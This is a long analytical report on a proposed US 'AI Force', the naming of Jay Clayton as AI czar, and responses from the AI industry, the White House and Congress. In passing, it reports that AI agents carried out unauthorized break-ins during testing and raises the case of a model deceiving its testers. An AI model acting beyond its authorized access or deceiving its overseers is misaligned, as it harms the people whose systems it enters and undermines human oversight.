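The defense press gave the announcement little attention at first. On 21 and 22 September, Nextgov, Defense One and Government Executive, which share an owner, ran versions of one article, Graham (2026), *Trump floats creating an ‘AI Force’*. Defense One's headline, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*, made the body sound like a trade promotion office, while Government Executive's version emphasized the question of what it would look like. The Pentagon does not appear to have issued its own statement. On 25 September, Klippenstein called the proposal the week's most overlooked story.

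Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, told Defense One that Trump's comparison with the Space Force was "the shape of an answer, but without the substance". He argued that the Space Force works because Congress can give it a doctrine, a budget and a system for managing its personnel, and that "there's no equivalent for AI".

Taken literally, this goes too far, because Congress could give an AI service a budget and a personnel system as easily as it gave them to the Space Force. Reiner's point is much stronger on doctrine, the agreed principles about what a force is for and how it should fight. Military space units had warned of missile launches and run satellites for decades before they got their own branch. AI has no obvious equivalent to those missions, since pilots, supply clerks and intelligence analysts each use it for a different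 purpose. Reiner added that "this" was more of a Defense Department lane, but Klippenstein's quotation breaks off there, and it is unclear whether Reiner meant space or AI.

Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, was more hopeful. She saw the AI Force as "a key vehicle" for building up AI expertise in the Defense Department and the rest of the federal government. The government does need that expertise, but it doesn't need a military branch to build it. A branch might even make this harder, since the Commerce Department or the Food and Drug Administration cannot fill its vacancies with another department's troops. A civilian corps of experts who moved between agencies would come closer to what she described. Her view and Reiner's are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, since the government may need many more AI specialists without needing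 a separate military service for them.

An AI Force would also have needed staff, and Curi noted that far fewer federal employees work solely on AI than worked in space-related jobs that the government could assign to the Space Force. She gave no figures, and the count depends heavily on whether it includes the many analysts and engineers who spend part of their time on AI. Still, the Space Force took over an existing command on its first day, and the government had no AI organization of comparable size to rename. Curi also thought that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, would be an easy fit for the czar's job if the AI Force ended up at the Pentagon.

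Klippenstein drew the bolder conclusion that a consensus had quickly formed that "some kind of military entity" should take over, and he dismissed the need for laws and budgets as something that rarely stops Washington. The NSA's history partly supports his second point, but the evidence for a consensus is thin. Of the people he quoted, Reiner doubted the whole comparison, Siskind was thinking of the entire government, and an unnamed industry representative worried that the Pentagon would try to dominate the technology sector.

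### The case for a separate AI service, and against it

The best argument for a separate service is that it might keep more AI specialists by promoting them for technical skill. Space specialists in the Air Force used to compete for promotion with pilots, in an organization that pilots ran, so Space Policy Directive 4 called for "appropriate career tracks" and a lasting community of space professionals. AI specialists in uniform can make a similar complaint. The military moves its officers to new posts every few years and tends to reward them for commanding units, which makes it harder to keep people whom technology companies would pay several times as much. A separate service could not match those salaries either.

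A separate branch can also make its own case for funding. Its chief sits on the Joint Chiefs of Staff and defends its budget before Congress, whereas the head of an office several levels down must first persuade a superior. The Space Force requested $30.1 billion for fiscal year 2024, about double its first budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Part of that growth came from space programs that the Army, the Navy and other parts of the Pentagon transferred to it during those years.

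A technical service can be small, which weakens Curi's point about staffing. At the December 2019 briefing, Barrett said that 40 operators ran the entire Global Positioning System in shifts, with little more than half a dozen on duty at a time. She described the Space Force as "technology-intensive and personnel scant". By the same reasoning, an AI service of a few thousand people could have been useful if it had had its own systems to run.

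The comparison fails on that condition. The Space Force operates particular machines in a particular place, whereas AI is a technique that every branch uses in the equipment it already has. If an AI service took over the software that picks out targets in drone footage, for example, the Air Force would have to ask another branch for help with its own aircraft. If the software stayed with the Air Force, the AI service would have little to operate. Mattis raised a similar objection to the Space Corps in 2017, when he was trying to make the branches work together more closely, and the objection is stronger for AI.

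In 2019, Raymond said that nearly all of the Air Force's space operators would join the Space Force and that most support staff, such as guards and civil engineers, would not. He expected difficulty with a middle group of engineers, intelligence staff and equipment buyers, only some of whom did space work. In an AI service, almost everyone would have fallen into this middle group. For example, an analyst who checks a model's analysis of satellite images is both an intelligence specialist and an AI worker, and their old unit would want to keep them.

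The armed forces also do not own the most capable AI. The Space Force buys satellites and rocket launches from private companies, but it controls many of the satellites once they are in orbit. Frontier models belong to companies that keep changing them and sell access to millions of other customers. An AI service would have depended on those companies for its main tool and much of its knowledge of how that tool behaves, so it would have been awkward for the service to investigate them.

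An AI Force modeled closely on the Space Force would in any case have had neither of the jobs that Trump's post described. The 2019 law gave the Space Force three duties: to protect American interests in space, deter aggression there and conduct space operations. It is not the Space Force's job to help rocket companies find customers or to prosecute them for fraud. The Commerce Department promotes the commercial space industry, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses private rocket launches.

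There is a decent case for better military careers in AI, and perhaps for a larger Pentagon office with its own budget. The case for a new military branch is weak and has little to do with the fears about AI that Trump was responding to in September.

### Whether Congress took up the idea

The debate over a Cyber Force gives some idea of how Congress might have received an AI service. Lawmakers have debated for several years whether to create a Cyber Force, which would take over the recruiting and training of the military's computer-warfare specialists. Its supporters start from a stronger position than supporters of an AI Force would have. Cyber Command already has thousands of specialists in dedicated teams, and their work of defending military networks and attacking those of adversaries is easy to describe. The complaint about careers is also well established, because each branch trains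 its own cyber staff and often moves them to other work.

Two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Siskind's employer, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, examined a plan to create such a force. *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (Stassis, 2026) reported that price and a setup time of at least one year. The price isn't comparable to the Space Force's first-year grant of $40 million, because that grant paid for setting up a headquarters and the Space Force inherited nearly everything else.

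Even so, the proposal failed. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, offered an amendment to the annual defense bill that would have placed a Cyber Force under the Army. It fell narrowly short in committee, according to *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (Novelly, 2026). Novelly also reported that the lawmakers advanced other provisions to examine Cyber Command's role and resources, so they accepted that there was a problem but did not agree that a new branch was the answer. An AI service would have faced the same doubts with less preparation behind it. It might also have competed with the Cyber Force for people, because the two kinds of work often overlap.

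The annual defense bill was the obvious way to create an AI Force, as it had been for the Space Force, but Trump's post came late in the bill's yearly cycle. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 on 5 June (Ripon Advance, *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own $1.15 trillion version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, nearly along party lines (Stassis, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*, 2026). That margin left much less room for an expensive new branch than the lopsided votes of 2019, although the final version of a defense bill often attracts more support than the first.

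Both versions predate the AI Force by about two months or more. A senator could still have proposed it on the floor, or House and Senate negotiators could have added it to the final text, but by 6 December 2026 there was no public sign of either, or of a separate bill to create it. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, welcomed what he called Trump's proposal for an "AI Force Czar", which a president can appoint without legislation. The administration does not seem to have asked Congress for anything more. In 2019, the Pentagon sent lawmakers a draft bill for the Space Force within two weeks of Trump's directive.

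## What was the AI czar meant to do, and who got the job?

On 4 October 2026 Trump gave the AI czar's job to Jay Clayton, who was already Director of National Intelligence, without having explained what the job was. Five days earlier, Curi (2026) had noted in *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar* that the czar's precise duties were still unknown.

### What a czar can and cannot do

A czar's influence comes from working for the president. The czar can bring together officials from several departments, press them to settle their disagreements, draft executive orders for the president to sign, and speak for him to companies and Congress. But the title alone does not give a czar the power to issue a regulation, spend an agency's budget or bring a lawsuit. Congress gives those powers to departments and agencies. A Cabinet secretary who dislikes a czar's plan can appeal to the president, who decides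 whether the czar prevails.

The AI czar had no source of authority besides the title, while more powerful czars have usually had one. William Simon, Richard Nixon's energy czar, could decide how to share out fuel during the oil embargo of 1973–74 because he also ran the Federal Energy Office, to which Nixon had delegated powers from a law Congress had just passed. The "drug czar" runs an office that Congress created in 1988 and reviews other agencies' drug-control budgets.

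### David Sacks and the months after he left

David Sacks had shown that an AI czar could shape policy. Trump announced in December 2024 that Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, would be his AI and cryptocurrency czar and advise on policy, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In January 2025 Trump ordered Sacks and two other advisers to produce an AI action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it that July.

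In December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws, Trump signed an order against them that Sacks had championed. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states and the commerce secretary to list the state laws that the administration considered too burdensome. Both had to consult Sacks, but he could not file a lawsuit or publish the list himself.

After leaving in March 2026, he became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Curi reported that he still talked to Trump and argued for light regulation. NPR described him as backing a slowdown in AI development, quoting his remark that technology leaders should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", but he seemed to be daring companies that wanted to slow down to do so without involving the government.

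Several officials then shared his work, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, represented Sacks's views inside the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not oversee AI testing, yet Amazon brought him its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had rarely dealt with AI but helped reopen communication with Anthropic after Bessent warned that its Mythos model could affect the financial sector.

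Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had the most direct effect on a company. In June he imposed export controls on Anthropic, in a dispute that led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios called the result effectively a licensing regime, although Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing in an executive order less than two weeks before. A czar could have urged Lutnick to act but could not have imposed the controls.

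These officials did not always get along. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The Treasury was also to share the lead on a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, although Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* described it as "relatively new to work on AI". A White House spokesperson said that Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together. If Axios's sources were right about the dispute, a czar could have helped to settle it.

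### A spokesperson or a coordinator?

In September, sources told Curi to expect a practiced spokesperson. They were describing a czar who would help the industry grow. A czar responsible for AI's image would even have had a reason to play down whatever the search for "BAD" found.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued for a White House coordinator. Klippenstein quoted him as saying on Fox News that AI's implications "spread across so many different agencies" that it was "really critical" to have someone working on all of them.

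A coordinator could serve either of Trump's aims, by getting departments to speed up permits for a data center or by making sure the FBI and the Commerce Department shared what they knew about a break-in by an AI agent. Coordination is probably more useful in the search for "BAD", because a company with something to hide will not point out that two agencies each hold half of the evidence, whereas one that wants a permit will chase the officials responsible.

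Klippenstein was unimpressed, remarking that a White House official would naturally want the AI Force to be in the White House. That is a fair point about motive, but the quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross suggests that Kratsios was right about the need. Congress created Kratsios's own office in 1976 partly to coordinate science and technology policy across the government, but it probably could not do the job because a science adviser has little influence over the Treasury or the Justice Department. A czar would probably have more influence only with Trump's active support.

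### The candidates

Curi named five people to watch, and each would have suggested a different idea of the job.

Scott Kupor headed the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, and had been the first employee of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His office runs the US Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into government for limited terms. Choosing him would have suggested that Trump wanted more AI experts across the agencies, which is close to what Siskind hoped the AI Force would provide.

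Sriram Krishnan, another Andreessen Horowitz veteran, had been a senior White House adviser on AI and had continued Sacks's work there after March. Appointing him would have continued the same policy. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive who founded the investment firm Social Capital, was the best match for the rebranding job. He hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks and others, so he was used to explaining technology to a large audience.

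Appointing Cairncross would have signaled that Trump saw AI mainly as a security problem. He had been involved in the government's handling of the Mythos release. But his appointment would also have put one side of the dispute with the Treasury in charge of resolving it.

Choosing Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and former Uber executive, would have suggested a military AI Force and a tougher line on Anthropic. He had been the public face of the Pentagon's fight with Dario Amodei earlier in the year, so he would have struggled to convince anyone that he was looking for "BAD" at Anthropic impartially.

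### How the ethics rules narrowed the field

The main conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for executive branch employees to participate "personally and substantially" in a government matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or business partner. The president is exempt, but the law applied to Sacks as a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government for a limited number of days a year under adapted ethics rules.

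An AI czar with a large portfolio of AI investments could hardly handle conflicts of interest as most officials can, by staying out of a few decisions, because the conflicts would cover most of the job. The czar would need to sell the investments or obtain a waiver, which the law allows if the appointing official finds the interest too small to affect the employee's integrity in the job. Sacks took steps to sell holdings in several companies, and the White House gave him waivers covering others.

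Full-time officials who have to sell an asset can postpone the capital gains tax by reinvesting the money in approved funds or government bonds, but special government employees cannot. Shares in private companies may also be hard to sell quickly. Curi thought divestment could rule out anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies were preparing to go public and their employees would have had to sell their stakes just before a potentially huge payday.

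*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, lists divestment rules among the reasons government cannot compete with industry for AI talent. The brief has a point about engineers, whose work may barely affect the value of their shares. The case for exempting a czar is much weaker, because a single change in export policy could make the czar's investments far more valuable.

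Curi noted that the rules favored people who already worked for the government. Kupor, Cairncross and Michael had all gone through Senate confirmation, which requires nominees to disclose their finances and agree on how to handle conflicts of interest. Palihapitiya had an investor's portfolio and would have had to start from the beginning.

### How Clayton was chosen

Clayton was not on Curi's list. On 29 September, when AI executives were visiting the White House, Axios asked Trump whom he wanted as czar. "I have somebody in mind," he replied. When the reporter asked about Clayton, Trump called him "a good man" and added, "He's right here. That's a good idea." The exchange does not make clear whether Trump had already settled on Clayton or simply liked the suggestion.

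Three days later, *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Lotz and Curi, 2026) reported that the announcement was close. A White House official dismissed such reports as "baseless speculation", but Trump confirmed the choice that Sunday. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026), published in Fortune, described the job as leading the new Super Intelligence Force, while NPR called Clayton the new AI czar. In practice, these were the same job. Kupor and Michael joined his task force.

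He also kept his intelligence post, an option the administration had been discussing beforehand, according to CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say*.

Clayton is a lawyer with a background in finance. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020 and then the private equity firm Apollo Global Management until 2025, according to Power 107 Radio's *Trump taps Jay Clayton as new DNI*. He left Apollo to become the US attorney in Manhattan, where his office prosecuted the former Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The office also indicted a soldier who had allegedly bet on Maduro's capture, according to Washington Examiner's *What to know about Jay Clayton, Trump's new pick for intelligence chief*.

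Trump had already turned to Jay Clayton once that year, when another appointment drew opposition. In June, according to PBS News' *What to know about Jay Clayton*, lawmakers from both parties objected to Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting intelligence director because he had no intelligence experience. Trump then nominated Clayton for the permanent post. A corporate lawyer called Clayton "an adult in the room" in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Taps Wall Street 'Adult in the Room' to Quell DC Uproar* (2026).

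Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Clayton "very qualified" in Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026), but the Senate confirmed him without Democratic support after he avoided questions about who won the 2020 election. He took office on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), so he had run the intelligence agencies for only two months when Trump gave him the AI job as well.

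Clayton's time at the SEC may be the best guide to how he would approach the job. When companies began raising money by selling new digital tokens in 2017, he argued that most of the tokens were securities under existing law. The SEC took a number of sellers to court rather than wait for Congress to write a new law. Critics in the industry complained that they had to learn the rules from lawsuits. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton's AI task force was likewise concentrating on current law to make companies behave responsibly.

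Clayton took the dangers of AI more seriously than Trump did in public. At his confirmation hearing in July he called AI "not only an opportunity but a threat", and he later told CNBC that it was a national security issue. But he agreed with Trump that pausing development would be a mistake, pointing out that other countries were continuing.

### An intelligence chief in charge of domestic policy

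DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the appointment put the head of US intelligence in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and the economy. American law has traditionally kept those roles apart. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it denied the agency police and subpoena powers to keep it from becoming a secret police force at home.

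One objection is that a czar who also runs intelligence could be tempted to go easy on AI companies that share personal data willingly. These companies hold records of what huge numbers of people ask their models, and intelligence agencies are interested in some of those records. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had let the agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans, but it expired in June after Congress failed to renew it. There is no public evidence that Clayton has gone easy on a company for sharing data, but outsiders would find this hard to check.

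An intelligence chief may also pay more attention to China and hackers than to jobs, electricity bills or children who use chatbots. Both posts are demanding. Axios reported in June that Trump wanted a smaller intelligence office for Clayton to run, which might leave him more time for AI, although shrinking an agency also takes a lot of management.

Clayton told CNBC that the AI leaders who had met at the White House also recognized the technology as a national security issue. His point is convincing for models that can break into computer networks, but it does not explain why the same person should handle AI's effects on consumers and workers.

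There are better arguments for choosing Clayton. White House advisers often refuse to testify before Congress, while the intelligence director appears before its committees regularly, so lawmakers have more chances to question him than they had to question Sacks. His intelligence job also consists largely of getting 18 agencies to cooperate, most of which he does not directly command. That is good practice for leading a task force that has to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

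The intelligence post lets him shape intelligence budgets and priorities, but it gives him no power over those factions. He cannot tell Lutnick which exports to restrict or order Bessent to leave AI to someone else. Unlike Simon in 1973, he did not gain control of the subject through his second job.

By 19 October, Clayton had received "mostly positive marks" in Washington, according to Gold, and one person she quoted called him "hyper-competent". These reviews came only a few days after the task force formally adopted its charter, which Gold had reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

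## How did the AI industry, the White House and Congress respond?

In the week after Trump's post, few people in Washington or Silicon Valley took a clear position on the AI Force because nobody could say what it was. Five of the largest AI companies did not answer a request for comment, and the White House left basic questions about it unanswered. Most people who welcomed the idea described it as something they already wanted.

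### The industry

Owen Dahlkamp and Brendan Bordelon of Politico sought the industry's reaction that same Saturday. Four industry representatives spoke anonymously because they lacked permission to speak publicly. "Nobody knows what the idea even is," one said, according to Slashdot's *Tech Industry Scratches Its Head Over Trump's 'AI Force' Proposal* (2026), which reproduces much of the Politico article. Another said that the White House had not widely sought the industry's views. Politico wrote that the industry was "not widely informed" beforehand. That wording does not rule out a private call to a few executives, but no such call has come to light.

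One of the four couldn't tell whether the AI Force would write new regulations or recommend ways to speed up AI development. A company would want a seat on a body that promotes AI, but strict limits on one that regulates it.

Another industry representative thought the comparison with the Space Force meant the Pentagon might be behind the plan. This person said the government would "use the Pentagon to try and dominate" AI instead of having civilian agencies regulate it. This was a guess based on one line of Trump's post, but it had some basis because the Pentagon had already tried to blacklist Anthropic. The remark also suggests that this person preferred civilian regulation to military control.

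Adam Kovacevich was the only trade group head Politico named. He leads Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as a progressive technology coalition. He thought Trump was torn between the pressure to say something and his own insistence, only days earlier, that the danger was a hoax. He said the White House had been "making up AI policy as it goes" since David Sacks left, and clearly missed having an organized leader. Kovacevich criticized the disorder but did not endorse either of the AI Force's aims. His praise for Sacks, who favored light regulation, suggests that companies valued a predictable contact in the White House at least as much as a new body.

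The clearest support came from Taylor Barkley, who handles federal government affairs at the Abundance Institute, a think tank aligned with the industry. He said the AI Force or the czar should have one job, to "keep the field open so entrepreneurs at every scale can compete". He argued that existing criminal and civil law could deal with bad actors, and that any new system of permissions would stifle the work America most needs.

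Barkley agreed with Trump about relying on existing law but gave the AI Force no part in enforcing it. His version would have dropped the search for "BAD" and kept only the promise not to hinder growth.

### The companies that did not comment

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia did not respond to Politico, according to *Заявление Трампа об ИИ потрясло индустрию. Компании ищут тайный смысл* (2026), ИноСМИ's Russian translation of Politico's article. Politico did not list Microsoft among these companies, and Microsoft's view is unknown. Axios and Fortune reports published over the next two days did not quote any of the six on the AI Force either.

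OpenAI, Anthropic and Google left a question unanswered on a Saturday, which is weak evidence that they disapproved, but they had good reasons to keep quiet. Their leaders had called for slower development only a week earlier, so praising a promise of unhindered growth would have looked inconsistent. Criticizing it would have risked another quarrel with Trump, especially for Anthropic, because Amodei was still a target of the administration, as Curi put it. All three companies had also disclosed break-ins by their own AI agents, so an AI Force that seriously searched for "BAD" would probably have started with them.

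Trump's post also didn't offer these companies the regulation or antitrust exemption that would have helped them most. Sam Altman had told Fortune that the leading labs might be close to a pact to slow development together. Either measure might have given them a safer legal way to do that, and regulation would also have bound any rival that refused to join. Ma reported that the customers who sued over that coordination on 18 September said they did not object to the companies asking the government for either one.

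The silence of Meta and Nvidia is a little harder to explain. Pantazi did not list either company's chief executive among the leaders who favored a slowdown, and Nvidia sells the chips that fill new data centers, so it stood to gain from almost anything that sped up construction. Jensen Huang had also taken Trump's call on stage five days before. Perhaps the two companies saw no point in endorsing a body that might turn out to belong to the Pentagon or the FBI. Several of the silent companies signed the White House accord ten days later, when they had a written text to consider.

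### Verdon's proposal for security clearances

Guillaume Verdon had the most specific plan for the AI Force. He is a former Google researcher who founded the AI hardware startup Extropic. Online, he is better known as Beff Jezos, the name he uses to promote "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In a post on X that Klippenstein quoted, Verdon wrote that any AI work on cyberdefense or biodefense should happen through AI Force contracts and "under strict clearance/export control, just like any sensitive defense work".

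Verdon's plan would have imposed security clearances and export controls on work in cyberdefense, which protects computers from attack, and biodefense, which protects people from dangerous germs, whether natural or deliberately released. A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information, granted after a background check. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, and under American rules an engineer can break them by showing the technology to a foreign colleague, even in their own office.

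The case for such controls is that defensive research can also help attackers. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix could also find them for a thief. A model that predicts how a virus might evade a vaccine could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Clearances would limit the number of people who learn these methods, and the government would know from the contracts who is doing the work.

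But many of the people who need cyberdefense, such as hospital technicians and volunteers who maintain free software, have no clearance and would wait months for one. Foreign citizens, many of whom work for American AI companies, generally cannot get one. Read literally, Verdon's "any sort" of work would also cover an antivirus company that uses AI to spot malicious files and a university laboratory that uses it to design vaccines. He presumably did not want all of them to wait for a federal contract, and a workable version would have needed a much narrower definition.

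Klippenstein described Verdon's idea as confining AI development to classified settings, and counted him among technology leaders who wanted their work funded through the military's "black budget" for secret programs. This overstates what Verdon wrote. He asked for contracts and clearances in two areas and did not mention secret funding. His plan would have left ordinary commercial AI alone, which is probably part of why Verdon, who dislikes restrictions on the technology, favored it.

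Verdon's AI Force would mainly have hired companies to do defensive work and decided which companies could do it. It would have needed a large budget from Congress to pay for the contracts, and new legal authority to stop companies without a contract from doing such work.

### The White House

The White House gave no immediate answer when ABC News, Axios and Politico asked about the AI Force on the day of the post, and it had still not explained the body by Monday morning. The post had surprised Trump's advisers too, so officials more likely had no explanation to give than were refusing to give one, despite Stanciuc's headline that the White House "will not say".

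Trump made this worse by announcing the proposal on Truth Social. A social media post doesn't require the preparation that goes into an executive order, which gives officials a text to explain and usually comes with a White House fact sheet and a briefing for reporters.

Politico called the AI Force a task force, a term Trump had not used, while Klippenstein's subheading called it a "proposed AI military branch". Neither term had any official basis at the time, though Politico's looks better in hindsight.

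Administration officials showed more interest in the czar's job than in the AI Force's duties. Some began to put themselves forward for the job, and people close to Sacks told Curi that he probably would not return. Kratsios called for a coordinator in the White House, which would have settled little beyond where the czar worked.

Neither Trump nor his press secretary seems to have explained the AI Force in the following two weeks. At the United Nations that week, Trump talked about a new name for AI, "super intelligence". On 29 September, at the launch of America.gov, a federal website with AI-powered search, he said that an executive order would make the name official. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

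Because the proposal was vague, nobody could say what the AI Force would cost or whom it would investigate. This helped Trump by giving opponents little to attack, but it also left supporters with nothing to defend and kept companies and agencies from preparing for it.

### Congress

Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, is the only member of Congress known to have directly welcomed the proposal that week. In the statement Klippenstein quoted, he said it "puts a needed focus on accelerating American innovation" and on removing barriers. He added that "China is moving fast" and that "America needs to move faster."

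McCormick endorsed growth and competition with China. His statement did not mention crime, misconduct, safety or a military branch. Klippenstein nevertheless treated it as a step toward a military branch, and called its reference to China a "national security red card". McCormick's phrase "AI Force Czar" combined the body with its expected leader, so it is unclear whether he supported a new organization.

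McCormick risked little in Washington by supporting the proposal, since there was no bill to vote on and no budget to find. If Trump had sent Congress a plan for a military AI Force, McCormick's committee would have helped to write the law. His support was riskier in Georgia, where removing barriers for the AI industry was not an obviously popular cause. In 2025 the state's voters had replaced two Republican utility regulators with Democrats after a campaign about electricity bills in which data centers were a major issue.

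The state's Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, was already campaigning on the opposite position. At a rally the weekend before Trump's post, he said that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", demand legislation from Congress and work toward an AI treaty (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*).

Klippenstein was looking for signs that Washington wanted a military AI Force, yet he quoted no other member of the armed services committees. That suggests there was little enthusiasm to report, although he may have missed some remarks. Republicans also disagreed about whether existing law was enough. Trump considered it adequate, but Josh Hawley's bill on liability for hacking by AI agents would have changed it.

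Democrats proposed federal bodies of their own. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, as reported in PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The next day, Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Neither bill looks like a reply to the AI Force, because such legislation usually takes more than five days to prepare.

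Warner's bill is the more useful comparison because it spells out what a policing body would do. Gatz (2026), in *Warner Warns AI Risks ‘No Longer Theoretical’*, described its main provisions:

- **The body:** a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with members from several agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Treasury, and independent technical experts.
- **Access:** developers of the frontier models it covers would give the board their weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 45 days before public release.
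- **Standards:** the board would set rules for testing models and securing the places where the tests happen, and for what AI agents may access and do.
- **Reporting:** companies would have to report serious safety and security incidents, which would go into a national database.
- **Penalties:** up to $250,000 per violation per day.

The 45-day rule alone would not have prevented the summer's break-ins that happened during testing, before any public release, but the test-site standards might have, if companies had followed them. The fines look modest for companies of this size, since a single year-long violation would cost at most about $91 million. The board would also sit in a department whose job includes promoting American business, so the bill would not entirely avoid the conflict between promotion and policing.

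On 29 September Warner complained that Trump's response to the industry's warnings was "to rename it and tell the companies developing it to regulate themselves". He was referring to the new name and the companies' voluntary accord. His criticism applies less to the AI Force, because Trump had at least promised that the government would look for wrongdoing.

On 2 December, Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders had made the declaration, although only the president has the legal power to do so, and that he would try again for a ban in January, when Democrats will control the Senate. The Democratic majority may not support a ban, because the party had not agreed on a single AI policy by September. Trump could also veto any bill that passed.

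### What the supporters wanted

Five named people spoke in favor of the AI Force or a White House AI coordinator that week. The gains and losses in the table are inferred from their positions.

| Supporter | Wanted it to | Aim endorsed | Could gain | Could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Barkley**, Abundance Institute | Keep regulation light | Growth | An ally in government against licensing | A later president could turn the body into a regulator |
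| **Verdon**, Extropic | Contract for defensive AI work and restrict access to it | Neither directly | A new federal customer for AI startups | Freedom to hire and sell abroad |
| **McCormick**, House of Representatives | Remove barriers and outpace China | Growth | Favor with Trump and possibly a role for his committee | Votes from opponents of data centers |
| **Siskind**, Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Build up AI expertise in government | Neither directly | A stronger Pentagon, which her think tank favors | Specialists whom existing agencies need |
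| **Kratsios**, White House | Coordinate the agencies | Either | Faster decisions on AI | Influence, if the czar outranked him |

None of the five made the search for "BAD" the main reason to create the AI Force. Hawley and Warner did want the government to act against AI companies, but they were asking for new legal duties, which a body relying on existing law could not have imposed. Trump could therefore have dropped that half of his promise without disappointing any of the AI Force's known supporters.

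## What did critics object to, and what did the public think?

Most of the criticism came from journalists and policy specialists. They objected that the AI Force had no content, that Trump had called the gravest danger a hoax before promising to look for harm, and that he was trying to calm voters before the midterms. Ken Klippenstein also warned about military secrecy. No AI safety organization or civil liberties group appears to have answered the post directly, and no published poll seems to have asked about the AI Force. But in polls from the same weeks, most Americans opposed new data centers, and far more people disapproved of Trump's handling of AI than approved.

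### The missing plan

Philip Reiner's complaint about the lack of substance was common. ABC News reported that the AI Force's task was unclear, and Yildirim called Trump's explanation vague.

This description is hard to dispute. The best defense is that presidents often announce a body before working out the details, as George W. Bush did with the Office of Homeland Security. But Bush named its director in the speech that announced it and said it would coordinate the country's defenses against terrorism. Trump named nobody and left the duties vague, so it is hard to say whether any later body fulfilled his promise.

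### Calling the danger a hoax

Officials have little reason to look for signs of uncontrollable AI if the president considers the fear of it a hoax. An investigator who suspected that a model had deceived its testers would first have to persuade superiors that this mattered. Adam Kovacevich came close to this objection when he noted that Trump felt pressure to act on a danger he had just dismissed.

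A hoax is a deliberate deception, so Trump was also accusing people of lying. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is some evidence that AI developers are sincere, though they could still be wrong. According to Yildirim, Coxon wrote that they "earnestly believe" their technology may wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

Trump's defenders can reply that officials can prosecute fraud without believing in the risk of human extinction. Klippenstein himself is skeptical of what he calls the "AI apocalypse narrative", and he still wants the public to watch closely what the government does with AI. The defenders' reply is good for cases where people use AI to steal money or identities, but less convincing for the summer's break-ins by AI agents, because an agent that does something nobody authorized is a small example of what the researchers fear. Officials who think the larger danger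 is invented may treat each such case as an isolated accident.

### Klippenstein's warning about secrecy

Four days before Trump signed the Super Intelligence order, Klippenstein compared the announcement to a Rorschach test. He wrote that experts and executives were explaining what the president "meant" in ways that suited their own interests. He called the result a "trillion-dollar Christmas wishlist" that taxpayers would fund without any say in it.

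Klippenstein predicted that the military would win this competition. Invoking China would turn AI into a matter of national security, where the military has the most money and influence, and secrecy would then hide what it was building. He imagined a 50-year debate like the one over nuclear weapons, with many conferences and treaties but little public control over the weapons themselves.

The first half of this argument fits the evidence well, since the AI Force's supporters did ask for quite different things that would have helped them. The second half is speculative, and the nuclear comparison only partly supports it. American officials concealed radiation experiments on unwitting patients for decades. But public alarm about radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, even though weapon designs stayed secret.

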